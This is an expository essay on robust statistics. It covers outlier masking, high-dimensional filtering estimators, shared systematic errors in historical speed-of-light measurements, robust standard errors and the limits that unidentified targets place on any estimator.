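Deleting the points that lie far from a least-squares line and fitting again often fails, because the outliers have already distorted the line used to identify them. This problem is called masking.

Masking can happen even with a single outlier. A common rule rejects any reading more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. For the five lengths with one slipped decimal point, the mean is 17.65 and the standard deviation is 25.41, so the reading of 63.1 lies only 1.79 standard deviations away. The rule would not reject a larger reading either, because the standard deviation grows with it, and in a sample of five no reading can lie more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. Rousseeuw and Hubert repeat the calculation using the median as the centre and the median distance from it, suitably scaled, as the measure of spread, which gives the same reading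 a score of 1,277.5.

Several outliers can mask one another even in a larger sample. The table gives each star's residual from each of the two lines, divided by the typical size of a residual for that line. These scores come from the data and the estimates of spread that SAS Institute reports.

| Star | Score, least squares | Score, least median of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (giant) | 0.7 | 12.3 |
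| 20 (giant) | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| 30 (giant) | 1.2 | 13.3 |
| 34 (giant) | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| 7 | −1.0 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 14 | −1.9 | 2.1 |
| 17 | −2.0 | −0.6 |

With least squares, no star's score reaches 2.5, and stars 14 and 17, which have the largest scores, are on the main sequence. An analyst who deleted the worst-fitting stars one by one would therefore start by removing good ones. Deleting the brightest giant, star 34, would not reveal the problem either, because the other three giants keep the slope negative, at −0.17. If star 34 were the only giant, however, its score would be 3.2 and the rule would flag it.

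Masking is harder to notice when there are too many variables to plot. Rousseeuw took 20 observations of wood density, each with five explanatory variables, and replaced four of the observations with outliers. Only one observation stood out in the least-squares residuals, and it was not one of the four. All four outliers were visible in the residuals from least median of squares.

### Correct measurements of another kind

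Rousseeuw and Hubert describe the giants' measurements as correct observations of "members of a different population". In another example, they plot the brain weights of 28 animal species against body weight, and the three outliers that the robust method finds are dinosaurs. They recommend investigating such points instead of simply deleting them.

A robust fit identifies the points that differ from the majority's pattern, but an analyst needs other knowledge to decide why they differ. Star 9 scores 3.5, above the usual cutoff, although it belongs to the main sequence. An astronomer who had only the two columns of numbers, and did not know that cool, bright stars exist, could not tell a giant from a main-sequence star with a badly mistyped temperature.

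Whether to discount the giants also depends on what is being estimated. It makes sense to set them aside when estimating how brightness rises with temperature along the main sequence, but doing so would be a serious mistake when estimating the total light from all 47 stars in the cluster, because the four giants produce about 41 percent of it. They resemble the very large incomes in Hampel's survey example.

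### Many dimensions

Masking gets worse as the number of measurements per observation grows. Suppose each observation has d = 1,000 coordinates, and each coordinate of the good points follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical good point then lies about √1,000, or 32, from the centre. An adversary who controls 5 percent of the points can put them all at one spot, also 32 from the centre. Each bad point looks ordinary if judged by distance alone, but together they move the mean by 1.6 standard deviations.

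Taking the median of each coordinate separately does not solve the problem. If the bad points lie far out on every coordinate, each median shifts by about 0.07. Over 1,000 coordinates these shifts combine to about 2.1, and the total grows as √d. Loh describes a better estimator, the Tukey median, which is the point that lies deepest within the data from every direction. With enough data, its error does not grow in this way, but its computing time grows roughly as n to the power d − 1, which makes it impractical for large d.

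In 2016 two groups found fast algorithms whose error grows little or not at all with the number of dimensions. One was Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors, and the other was Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala. Diakonikolas's group used a method called filtering, which relies on the fact that bad points cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance in some direction. If a fraction ε of the points moves the mean by δ, those points must lie δ/ε away from the good ones on average, which adds at least (1 − ε)δ²/ε to the variance in the direction the mean moved. At 5 percent contamination, moving the mean by 1 adds at least 19 to a variance that should be 1.

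The basic filter for bell-curve data with a known variance of 1 in every direction repeats these steps:

1. Find the direction in which the data have the greatest variance.
2. If that variance is close to 1, stop and report the mean of the remaining points.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies along that direction, remove points from the distances where there are clearly more than a bell curve would produce, and start again.

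In the example with 1,000 coordinates, the variance is greatest in the direction of the bad cluster, where it is about 48. Along that direction, almost all the good points lie within 4 of the centre and the bad points lie at 32, so the filter easily removes the bad ones.

The final error depends on how close to 1 the variance must be before the filter stops. Even in clean data, the most extreme fraction ε of points contributes a variance of order ε log(1/ε), and an adversary can imitate those points, so the filter must tolerate an excess of about that size. Setting δ²/ε equal to ε log(1/ε) gives

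δ ≈ ε√log(1/ε)

up to a constant factor. At 5 percent contamination the expression equals 0.09, whether there are ten coordinates or ten thousand. Loh gives the sample size needed as roughly d log d. No estimator can achieve an error smaller than the order of ε, so filtering comes close to the best possible.

Filtering still needs most of the points to be good. The proof of the one-half limit works in any number of dimensions, because an adversary can shift half of the points along any direction. Suppose 60 percent of the points form a bad cluster with the expected bell-curve shape and 40 percent form a good one. The direction of greatest variance runs between the two clusters, and a filter that keeps the larger one throws away the good data. Methods that work when most points are bad require extra information or give several candidate answers.

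Rousseeuw and Hubert warn that when errors affect single entries in a table instead of whole rows, a small percentage of bad entries can spoil a large percentage of the rows. If 1 percent of entries are wrong, independently of one another, and each row has 100 entries, about 63 percent of rows contain at least one error, so the clean rows are no longer a majority. If every row contains the same error, the variance does not change in any direction, so the filter removes nothing and the whole error remains in the mean.

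## Speed-of-light measurements that agreed on a wrong value

People usually discover an error shared by every observation only when someone finds the true value in another way. Physics has many such cases because later experimenters measured the same constants far more accurately. The modern figure for the speed of light in a vacuum is exactly 299,792.458 km/s, and it now defines the metre. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, recount that physicists fixed this figure in 1983 on the basis of a 1972 measurement with a stated error of 1.1 metres per second, which other laboratories' results supported. Earlier measurements were often wrong by tens of kilometres per second, so we can treat the modern figure as the true value when judging them.

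### Newcomb's 66 readings

In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb and his assistants timed light over 7.44242 kilometres of air. Statisticians still use the 66 readings as a standard example of data with outliers. The usual list gives each time as the number of nanoseconds above 24,800. Two readings are −44 and −2, and the rest lie between 16 and 40. According to *Newcomb, self-educated polymath, and his data*, Newcomb discarded the −44 but kept the −2.

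R Documentation's *Newcomb's Measurements of the Passage Time of Light* gives the true value on this scale as 33.02. The page adds the readings to 24 microseconds, but 24.8 microseconds fits the distance. The estimates below use the readings listed in *Estimating the speed of light using Simon Newcomb's measurement*.

| Estimate | Value | Distance below 33.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 66 readings | 26.21 | 6.81 |
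| Median | 27.00 | 6.02 |
| Huber's estimate, k = 1.14 | 27.37 | 5.65 |
| Mean without the six lowest and six highest | 27.43 | 5.59 |
| Mean without −44 and −2 | 27.75 | 5.27 |

Removing the two outliers corrects less than a quarter of the error in the mean. The remaining error of 5.27 nanoseconds makes the measured speed of light about 64 km/s too high. A stricter rule, which rejects every reading more than 2.5 robust standard deviations from the median, does slightly worse because it also removes the readings of 39 and 40, lowering the mean to 27.37. It keeps two readings of 16, even though they are 17 nanoseconds from the true value and the rejected 39 is only 6 away.

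Removing the outliers also makes the wrong answer look more certain. It cuts the standard error of the mean from 1.32 to 0.64 and narrows the 95 percent confidence interval from 23.6–28.9 to 26.5–29.0. The true value is 5.1 standard errors from the mean of all 66 readings and 8.3 from the mean without the outliers.

Newcomb's data do not fit the contamination model with a small ε and good readings centred on the true value. Only eight of the 66 readings exceed the true value, 33.02. If good readings fall equally often on either side of it, at most about 16 can be good, and about three quarters would have to be bad. That is well past the point at which any estimator can reliably find the good group.

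No outlier test could have revealed the problem. Suppose every reading contains the same error b. A translation-equivariant estimate T, meaning one that moves with the data when a constant is added, then contains b too, and b drops out of the residuals:

(xᵢ + b) − T(x₁ + b, …, xₙ + b) = (xᵢ + b) − [T(x₁, …, xₙ) + b] = xᵢ − T(x₁, …, xₙ)

Adding 5.27 to each of Newcomb's readings would make the mean of the 64 equal the true value, but the histogram would keep its shape and the same readings would stand out. Any test that uses only the residuals would therefore give the same result for the shifted data as for the original data.

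The real error may not have been exactly constant. Any variation between readings would add to the scatter, but the average error would still shift the mean without affecting the residuals.

### Eleven estimators on real data

Newcomb's readings were part of a well-known test of robust statistics. Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, noted that most earlier comparisons of estimators had relied on theory or computer-generated samples. He tried eleven estimators on twenty historical data sets and compared the results with modern values. The data were measurements of the sun's parallax in 1761 (the small angle from which astronomers calculated its distance), the density of the earth in 1798 and the speed of light around 1880. Lightly trimmed means did somewhat better than the plain mean, but the plain mean compared favourably with many of the newer estimators.

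Stigler considered both the bias in the data sets and their departures from a bell curve. Defenders of robust methods replied that the bias undermined the comparison. Hampel (1997), in *Is statistics too difficult?*, called the study misleading because it ignored the consequences of systematic errors, and noted that discussants had raised this objection when Stigler's paper appeared.

The arithmetic supports the objection. If all the readings share a bias b and an estimator adds an error e of its own, the squared distance from the true value is

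(b + e)² = b² + 2be + e²

A comparison of estimators is meant to measure e², the square of an estimator's own error. But if the instrument's bias b is five times as large as e, the middle term, 2be, is ten times as large as e², and it is positive or negative depending on whether e and b have the same sign. An estimator can therefore score well because its own error partly cancels the instrument's.

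In Newcomb's data the outliers lie on the same side as the bias, so discarding them helps. Suppose they had fallen equally far on the other side of the main group, at 57.5 and 99.5. The plain mean, which has no protection against outliers, would then have been 29.29, closer to 33.02 than the median at 28 or the cleaned mean at 27.75. This would have happened only because the two bad readings, by chance, partly offset the error in the rest.

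Some of the twenty data sets also shared a bias. *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data* explains that Stigler took 100 readings made by the physicist Albert Michelson in 1879 and split them into five sets of 20 for convenience. All but two of the readings exceed the modern value for the speed of light in air, so the five sets repeated much the same error. *Comparing the data of Michelson and Newcomb* shows that Newcomb's speeds were also too high, though by less than Michelson's.

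Stigler's result still matters to someone who wants the value of a physical constant, because the choice of estimator often made little difference compared with the bias. It is much weaker evidence of how well robust estimators handle stray readings, which is what they were designed to do.

### Errors that drift

Newcomb recognized both problems early. Hampel credits him with modelling errors as a mixture of bell curves in 1886, long before Tukey and Huber, and with describing "semisystematic errors" in 1895. These errors persist for a while and then drift, so readings taken close together in time tend to be wrong in the same direction.

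Drifting errors make averages less precise than the usual formula implies. In the data that Hampel and his colleagues studied, the variance of the mean of n measurements falls in proportion to 1/n^α instead of 1/n, where α is between 0 and 1 and depends on the series. In 135 chemical measurements that Gosset published in 1927, the true variance of the mean was about 20 times the value calculated by assuming independence, so the mean was only about as precise as the mean of seven independent measurements.

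The group found the same pattern in about 3,000 readings of the speed of light that Michelson and two colleagues published in 1935. Even stretches of data that looked stable were strongly correlated over long periods. Hampel concluded that statistics does not work for "absolute constants", except in rather small samples. He also concluded that it can work for differences between conditions if the experimenter mixes the conditions well over time. Much of the drift then cancels, as the 3 grams did when the same scale weighed two objects.

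### A decade of agreement

Michelson began the experiment behind those 3,000 readings in 1929, near Laguna Beach in California. A rotating mirror sent light to a fixed mirror, which reflected it back. By the time the light returned, the rotating mirror had turned slightly, and the resulting displacement of the image gave the travel time. Michelson died early in the work, and Francis Pease and Fred Pearson completed it over two years.

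Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, describes the next measurements. Anderson and Hüttel used a different method, based on an electro-optical device called a Kerr cell. Each sent light of rapidly varying brightness along two paths of different lengths and calculated its speed from the lag between the signals. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of the physical constants, combined these results with others.

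| Result | Speed (km/s) | Stated error | Distance from modern value | Distance divided by stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | ±6 | −18.5 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | ±15 | −21.5 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | ±10 | −21.5 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | ±14 | −16.5 | 1.2 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 | ±4 | −16.5 | 4.1 |
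| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | ±9 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 | ±2 | +3.5 | 1.8 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | ±0.25 | +0.2 | 1.0 |

The values for Anderson in 1937 and Hüttel include a later correction for how light signals travel in air. The original figures were 299,764 and 299,768 km/s.

The four experimental results up to 1941 lie within 5 km/s of one another, and all are at least 16 km/s too low. Their mean is 299,773 km/s and their median is 299,772.5 km/s, so a robust estimator would have given almost the same value. Combining the results made an error this large look less plausible. Two of the four are within 1.5 stated errors of the modern value, but Birge's recommended value is four stated errors away.

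Essen published an almost exactly correct value in 1947, but it was the outlier. If we use the median of the five experimental results then in the table as the centre and scale the median distance from it as before, Essen's value scores 4.3, well above the usual cutoff of 2.5, and none of the others reaches 1. An analyst who applied the rule would have discarded the only accurate measurement.

Discarding the outlying result had worked for Birge in 1929. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, describes how he chose among three values: 299,796 ± 4 km/s from Michelson's earlier work, 299,790 ± 10 km/s from Rosa and Dorsey, and 299,700 ± 30 km/s from Mercier. Birge set Mercier's value aside, partly because he doubted the theory behind it, and adopted Michelson's, which was only 3.5 km/s from the modern value. The value he recommended in his 1942 review was based on more data and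 had the same stated error of ±4 km/s, but it was nearly five times as far off.

In both years, Birge gave more weight to measurements that agreed with each other. Grégis explains that such a weighted average is legitimate only if no unknown systematic error affects the results, and that agreement among them does not rule one out.

### Good readings and bad readings

Birge's treatment of the 1935 data closely resembles a robust analysis. The readings had a sharp peak near 299,774 km/s and long tails. He split them into a narrow distribution of "good" observations and a broad, nearly flat distribution of "bad" ones, the same form as Huber's contamination model. The standard deviation was 13.3 km/s for all the readings and 6 km/s for the good ones, and Birge used the smaller figure as the error of the result.

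The good readings were also centred about 18 km/s too low, though the split may have been a reasonable description of the data. The modern value is less than one and a half standard deviations away if the error is 13.3 km/s, which would not have been surprising, but three away if the error is 6. Birge's narrower figure described how closely the best readings agreed with one another, but physicists used it as a measure of how close those readings were to the true value.

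Even ±6 km/s was wider than the uncertainty the textbook formula gives. Dividing 13.3 km/s by the square root of 3,000 gives a standard error of only 0.24 km/s, and the modern value differs from the published result by about 76 times that amount.

### Why the laboratories agreed

In 1957, Birge found it strange in retrospect that eight results from six investigators, using four quite different methods, had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. One would hardly expect the remaining systematic errors of different methods to have the same sign and similar sizes.

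The four experimental results in the table show the same pattern. If their stated errors were correct and independent, values this close together would occur only about 1 percent of the time. Agreement that is too good can therefore be a sign that the results influenced one another or that the stated errors are too large. It doesn't show whether the results are too high or too low, or by how much, because a small shared error would produce the same agreement as a large one.

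Birge argued that the measurements agreed because experimenters stop looking for mistakes once their results come close to the accepted value. He wrote that a new precision instrument has many faults at first and gives results far from that value, so the investigator looks for the causes and removes them one by one.

Laboratories can end up with the same error if they stop looking for faults once their results are close to the accepted value. Suppose the true speed is 299,792 km/s, the accepted value is 299,776, and a new apparatus first gives 299,740. The experimenter finds and corrects two faults, one that lowered the result by 20 and another that lowered it by 15. The result is now 299,775, so the experimenter stops looking and misses a third fault that lowers it by 17. Another laboratory with entirely different faults can reach the same figure by making only valid corrections and stopping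 when its result is close to the accepted value.

The timing fits this account, because Birge had already proposed 299,776 ± 4 in 1934, partly from preliminary readings in Michelson's last experiment. Anderson and Hüttel therefore had a published figure with a small stated error to compare theirs with. Isaac counts Birge among those who contributed to the agreement that he later explained. The explanation is still an inference, because Isaac gives no laboratory record of anyone stopping at the accepted value.

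### Distances on the ground

Essen's 1947 measurement used electromagnetic waves in a cylindrical resonator, and Bergstrand's used a Kerr cell with a light path of several kilometres. Further evidence came from Oboe, a British system that guided bombers during the Second World War by timing radar signals between an aircraft and two ground stations. Its engineers found consistent discrepancies when they used the official value for the speed of light, and removed most of them by changing the value to 299,787.6 km/s.

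Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy while adapting the American system Shoran for surveying. A radar distance is the speed of the signal multiplied by half its travel time, so a speed that is too low makes every distance too short. Birge's value shortens a distance of 300 kilometres by about 16 metres. Aslakson had ground surveys for some of his lines, and the radar distances did not match them. He checked the equipment and the calculations for other causes. Finally, he treated the surveyed distances as known and solved for the speed of light, getting an average of 299,792.4 km/s.

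Mary Jane Camplair of the US Army Map Service had independently found the single multiplier that best reconciled all the Shoran distances with the maps. It implied a speed of 299,792.3 km/s. Her analysis also showed that the discrepancy varied with distance. This helped to identify the source of the error, because a wrong speed makes an error proportional to distance, whereas a fixed delay in the electronics adds the same number of metres to every line.

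Isaac gives much of the credit to precision. Shoran's repeated measurements agreed so closely that Aslakson could not dismiss the discrepancy as noise, and Bergstrand's 1950 result had a random error far smaller than Birge's stated error. But the 1935 result had also gained its authority from high precision. Aslakson had, in addition to precise radar readings, a set of distances that did not depend on the speed of light, and he could learn about that speed from the readings only by comparing them with those distances.

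Physicists moved to the new value gradually. In a January 1951 survey, Bearden and Watts recommended a value between the old group of measurements and the new one. DuMond and Cohen left out every measurement before Aslakson's when they assessed the data available in 1952. In 1957 an international radio organisation adopted 299,792.5 ± 0.4 km/s.

### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Experimenters can prevent the kind of stopping Birge described by hiding from themselves how close they are to the expected result. In a blind analysis, someone adds a constant to the data without telling the analysts its value. The analysts find and correct errors as usual, and learn the constant only when they have finished. It helps here that a constant shift leaves the residuals unchanged, because the analysts can still study the scatter of the data without knowing the answer.

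Isaac describes an elaborate case from Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory. In 2021, Fermilab published a measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider had slightly altered the rate of the clock that timed the data. Six groups then analysed the data, each with a further hidden offset in its software. The groups finalised their results before anyone removed the software offsets, and the collaboration decided to publish before it learned the true clock rate.

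Blinding stops the expected answer from influencing the analysis, but it does not correct errors from a faulty part that no one has thought to check. If several laboratories work blind, their remaining errors are more likely to differ, and physicists can infer from a disagreement between the results that at least one laboratory has missed something.

### How often stated errors are too small

The speed of light is one of several constants with such a history. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, a chapter based on work from 1986, describe Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. It was wrong by 0.6 percent, or three standard deviations, because Millikan had used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Six measurements of a quantity that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well before 1973.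 Later, more accurate measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explained the difference.

The two researchers also compared published error estimates with better values that came later. A 98 percent confidence interval should miss the true value 2 percent of the time. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7 percent of the intervals missed. In seven other groups of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share that missed ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

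Youden's *Systematic Errors in Physical Constants* (1961) proposed a simple reason why careful laboratories disagree so much. Suppose an apparatus has ten components, and each shifts the result up or down by one unit with equal probability. The shifts partly cancel, but their total is at least four units in either direction about a third of the time, and at least six units about one time in nine. Repeating the measurement with the same apparatus doesn't change this total. A second laboratory has its own ten shifts, so the two results can easily differ by several times the error that either laboratory expected from a single component.

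Under this account, results from different laboratories are useful because their errors are independent. The truth has an even chance of lying between two laboratories' results, and a three in four chance of lying between the highest and lowest of three. For a safer interval, Youden suggested extending the range of three results by its own width at each end. If the errors follow a bell curve, the odds that this interval contains the truth are slightly better than twenty to one.

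The results of 1935, 1937 and 1940 show how much Youden's interval depends on the measurements being independent. They were 299,774, 299,771 and 299,771 km/s, which gives an interval from 299,768 to 299,777 km/s, more than 15 km/s below the modern value. Youden conceded that an error with the same sign in every result would spoil the calculation. If the eight results that Birge discussed had been independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance of all eight falling on the same side of the true value would have been 1 in 128.

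Youden recommended deliberately changing the apparatus. In one measurement of gravity, experimenters made 32 drops with each of two measuring rules. The averages differed by 0.0015 cm/s², about eight times the standard error of the difference, so the choice of rule affected the result even though readings taken with the same rule agreed closely. He also recommended duplicating other important components and swapping several at a time in planned combinations. With seven components, eight such combinations give the same precision as changing one component at a time but require only a quarter of the measurements.

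Swapping components turns part of a constant error into visible differences, which the experimenter can average or investigate. This exposes the error only as far as the alternatives differ. Youden acknowledged that both rules might be wrong by the same amount, and exchanging them would not reveal that error. To find it, the experimenter needs a length known from some other source.

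## Robust standard errors and what data cannot identify

Researchers who suspect that their model is wrong often report robust standard errors. A standard error estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample. The usual formula for it relies on the model being right, while the robust version relies on fewer assumptions. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, found the robust version in 66 percent of the regression articles that the *American Political Science Review* published from 2009 to 2012, and estimated that about a thousand new articles a month use it across all fields. The method changes the stated uncertainty but not the estimate itself, so it doesn't give the general protection against a wrong model that its name suggests.

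### The closest wrong model

Many of these estimates come from maximum likelihood. If the assumed family of distributions contains the true one, the estimate approaches it as the sample grows. If it doesn't, the estimate usually still settles on something. Breheny (2025), in *Likelihood with an incorrect model*, explains that it approaches the value θ* (theta star) that minimises

E[log p*(X) − log p_θ(X)]

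Here p* is the true distribution of the data, p_θ is a member of the assumed family, and E is an average over p*. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, so when the assumed family doesn't contain p*, maximum likelihood finds the member closest to it.

Breheny's example fits a bell curve to data from a gamma distribution, which is skewed and has no negative values. The mean and variance are both 4, and the closest bell curve matches both. But it gets the tails wrong, putting 2.3 percent of values below zero and 0.13 percent above 10, where the true figure is 1 percent. An analyst can safely use this model to estimate the average, but not the chance of an extreme value.

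### The sandwich formula

Huber worked out in 1967 how much the estimate varies around θ*, and the econometrician Halbert White developed the result for regression in 1980 and for likelihood models in general in 1982. In a large sample of n independent observations, the variance is

B⁻¹MB⁻¹ / n

B is the average curvature of one observation's log-likelihood at θ*, and M is the variance of its slope there. The estimate is more precise when the curvature is sharper and less precise when the slope varies more. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because M sits between two copies of B⁻¹. With a single parameter it becomes M/(nB²), which has the same form as Huber's 1964 variance for an M-estimator. If the model is right, M equals B and the formula reduces to the usual variance formula.

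Suppose inspectors count the defects in 100 rolls of cloth, and the counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 16. The analyst assumes a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean. For this model, B is 1/4 and M is 16/4², or 1. The usual standard error of the mean is √(4/100), or 0.2, and the sandwich standard error is √(16/100), or 0.4. Using the sandwich standard error widens the 95 percent interval from 3.6–4.4 to 3.2–4.8, and the wider interval correctly describes how precisely the sample measures the average count.

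If the inspectors overlook one defect in five, the true average is 5, which lies outside both intervals. The sandwich formula uses only the recorded counts, so it cannot account for defects the inspectors missed.

Robust standard errors are also not robust in Huber's original sense. Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) point out in *Models as Approximations I* that the formula for regression averages squared residuals, so a few extreme observations can distort it. The variance correction can also fail. Hansen (2025) shows in *Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression* that confidence intervals based on the conventional versions have a worst-case coverage of zero, and recommends an alternative that recomputes the estimate with parts of the data left out.

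### Is the closest model worth estimating?

The statistician David Freedman objected to the whole approach in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2006, reprinted 2009). He argued that if the model is nearly right, the usual standard errors are too, and the correction adds little. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich estimator may correct the variance estimate, but the parameters are probably meaningless "except perhaps as descriptive statistics". He saw no reason for applied researchers to care about the variance of "an estimator for the wrong parameter".

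The cloth example falls between Freedman's two cases. The Poisson model is badly wrong about the spread of the counts, but the average count is still meaningful, and its usual standard error is half what it should be. Freedman's objection is much stronger when the inspectors overlook defects, because the average of the recorded counts is then the wrong quantity.

King and Roberts want researchers to keep computing robust standard errors but use them to check the model. Robust and usual standard errors should roughly agree if the model is right, so a large gap is evidence that the model is wrong, and the estimate may be wrong too. They reanalysed a 2003 study that concluded that multilateral aid favours countries with small populations. Its robust standard error for one population term was 0.72, against 0.37 for the usual one. After King and Roberts transformed the extremely skewed aid shares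 to look more like a bell curve, the standard errors agreed and the conclusion reversed, with aid favouring countries with large populations. In a second study, on foreign investment, the gap came from removing the same straight-line trend from every country's data. When they allowed curved trends that differed by country, the estimated effect of trade agreements was no longer statistically significant.

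The aid reversal calls for some caution, because averaging transformed shares gives the largest ones less weight than averaging the shares themselves, so the new model partly estimates a different quantity. The two standard errors can also agree when the estimate is wrong. If the analyst of the cloth data replaced the Poisson distribution with one that fits the counts, the standard errors would agree, but the estimated average would still be 4 instead of 5. King and Roberts acknowledge that an omitted variable can bias an estimate without leaving any sign in the residuals.

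Other statisticians see no need to defend the model. White showed that the sandwich formula remains valid in large samples even when a researcher fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Buja and colleagues build on this result by defining the slope as that of the straight line with the smallest average squared error in the population. This line exists whether or not the relationship is straight. A study of 505 census tracts in Los Angeles shows that the choice of standard error matters. The number of homeless people rose with the share of industrial property, and the slope was 2.8 standard errors from zero by the usual formula but only 1.5 by the sandwich formula. For median income, the sandwich standard error was smaller than the usual one.

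The best-fitting line depends on where the x values lie. Suppose y is exactly x². If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line has a slope of 1, and if it is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the slope is 2. Two researchers could study the same relationship without measurement error and correctly report different slopes. Buja and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers must rethink what a slope means.

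A best approximation can also mislead researchers about the effect they want to measure. Armstrong simulated a common method for studying programmes that people enter when their score passes a cutoff, such as a scholarship for students above a certain mark. The researcher fits one straight line below the cutoff and another above it, and takes the jump between them at the cutoff as the programme's effect. In the simulation the true relationship was a smooth curve and the programme had no effect, but the fitted lines showed a jump of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.096, about four standard errors from zero. The jump between the best-fitting lines is well defined, and a larger sample would measure it more precisely, but it is not the effect of the programme.

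An error in one part of a model sometimes does no harm. Reid's *Models and parameters* discusses a study of survival times in matched pairs, where one member of each pair is treated. Each pair has its own death rate, and even if the analyst assumes entirely the wrong distribution for how those rates vary between pairs, the estimated treatment effect still approaches the true one as the number of pairs grows. The model multiplies the pair's rate by some factor for one member and divides it by the same factor for the other, so the ratio of their survival times does not depend on the pair's rate. The estimate is protected only if the model is right about the comparison within pairs.

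### Two worlds that produce the same data

The dispute turns on whether the distribution of the data determines the quantity the researcher wants. A general result puts a floor under the error of every estimator, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let a possible world be a value of the target together with the distribution that clean data would have. Then define

ω(ε) = the largest |T₁ − T₂| among pairs of worlds whose data distributions are within total variation distance ε

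T₁ and T₂ are the targets in the two worlds. In 1991, David Donoho and Richard Liu used this quantity, the modulus of continuity, to study general estimation problems. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) applied it to contaminated data in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*.

Suppose an adversary supplies a fraction ε of the data, and take two worlds whose clean distributions have densities p₁ and p₂ and are a distance of ε/(1 − ε) apart. In the first world, the adversary puts bad readings where p₂ is higher than p₁, in proportion to the difference. In the second, the adversary does the reverse. In both worlds the analyst receives data with the density

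(1 − ε) · max(p₁, p₂)

The area under max(p₁, p₂) is 1 plus the distance, or 1/(1 − ε), so multiplying by 1 − ε gives a total area of 1. The analyst's data have the same distribution in both worlds, and so do any estimator's estimates. If the targets differ by D, every estimate is at least D/2 away from one of them. In at least one of the worlds, the estimator must be off by D/2 or more at least half the time.

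It takes fewer bad readings to make two worlds look alike when they are closer together. Since ε/(1 − ε) is never smaller than ε, the argument covers every pair in the definition of ω(ε), so no estimator can guarantee an error below half of ω(ε), whatever the sample size.

For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres δ apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. At 10 percent contamination, δ is 0.28. The smallest possible worst-case bias is half that, 0.14, and the median achieves it.

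Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the worst-case error is at least the larger of the ordinary sampling error and ω(ε). When estimating the centre of a bell curve, the sampling error is proportional to 1/√n and ω(ε) is roughly proportional to ε, so the two are similar when about √n readings are bad. A sample of 10,000 can therefore contain about 100 bad readings before contamination becomes the larger source of error.

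In this example, ω(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does. Clean data from worlds with different centres have different distributions, so we can tell the worlds apart with enough clean data. This property is called identification, and it implies that ω(0) = 0. Classical robust statistics assumes that clean data would identify the target.

Structural misspecification can break this assumption. Suppose the analyst knows only that the scale's constant error is at most 5 grams in either direction. A 45-gram object on a scale that adds 5 grams gives the same distribution of readings as a 55-gram object on a scale that subtracts 5. These worlds are at distance zero and their targets differ by 10 grams, so ω(0) is 10 and no estimator can guarantee an error below 5 grams. Trimming outliers or taking more readings cannot help, because the readings, including the outliers, have the same distribution in both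 worlds. If the constant error is unbounded, ω(0) is infinite. A similar problem arises when different combinations of values and decision-making habits would lead a person to make the same choices.

### A shift that passes for corruption

The guarantees of robust statistics cover a shared error if it is small enough, but a robust estimator does not necessarily remove it. Suppose good readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an instrument adds 0.5 to every reading. The total variation distance between the good and shifted distributions is 2Φ(0.25) − 1, or about 0.20. An adversary could produce the shifted distribution by replacing low values with higher ones in about a fifth of the good readings.

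Overwriting a fifth of the data changes the share of readings below any point by at most 20 percentage points. Half the readings lie below the observed median, so between 30 and 70 percent of the good distribution lies below it. The observed median is therefore guaranteed to be within about 0.52 standard deviations of the true centre.

The guarantee holds, since the median of the shifted readings is off by 0.50. But the mean is also off by 0.50, so using the median corrects nothing. The table repeats the calculation for other shifts, all in standard deviations.

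| Shift in every reading | Total variation distance | Median's guaranteed maximum error | Median's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.38 | 1.19 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 | 0.48 | 2.15 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | No limit | 1.5 |

The guaranteed maximum is at least as large as the shift, because it must cover the shifted distribution. At a shift of about 1.35, the distance reaches one half and there is no longer a guaranteed maximum.

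Huber's contamination formula cannot describe the shift for any ε below 1. The formula keeps a fraction 1 − ε of the good readings in every region and adds bad ones, whereas shifting the whole bell curve to the right removes nearly all of the very low readings. Total variation distance allows readings to be removed from one region and added in another, so under it a shared error and a corrupted fifth of the data can count as the same thing.

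### Reporting a range

When the data do not determine the target, an analyst can report every value that remains possible. Manski and Horowitz (1995) argued in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* that this makes more sense than reporting a single estimate. Their criticism of single estimates applies to ordinary robust statistics as well as to structural errors, because contamination alone leaves the centre of the good data partly undetermined, as Huber had noted in 1964.

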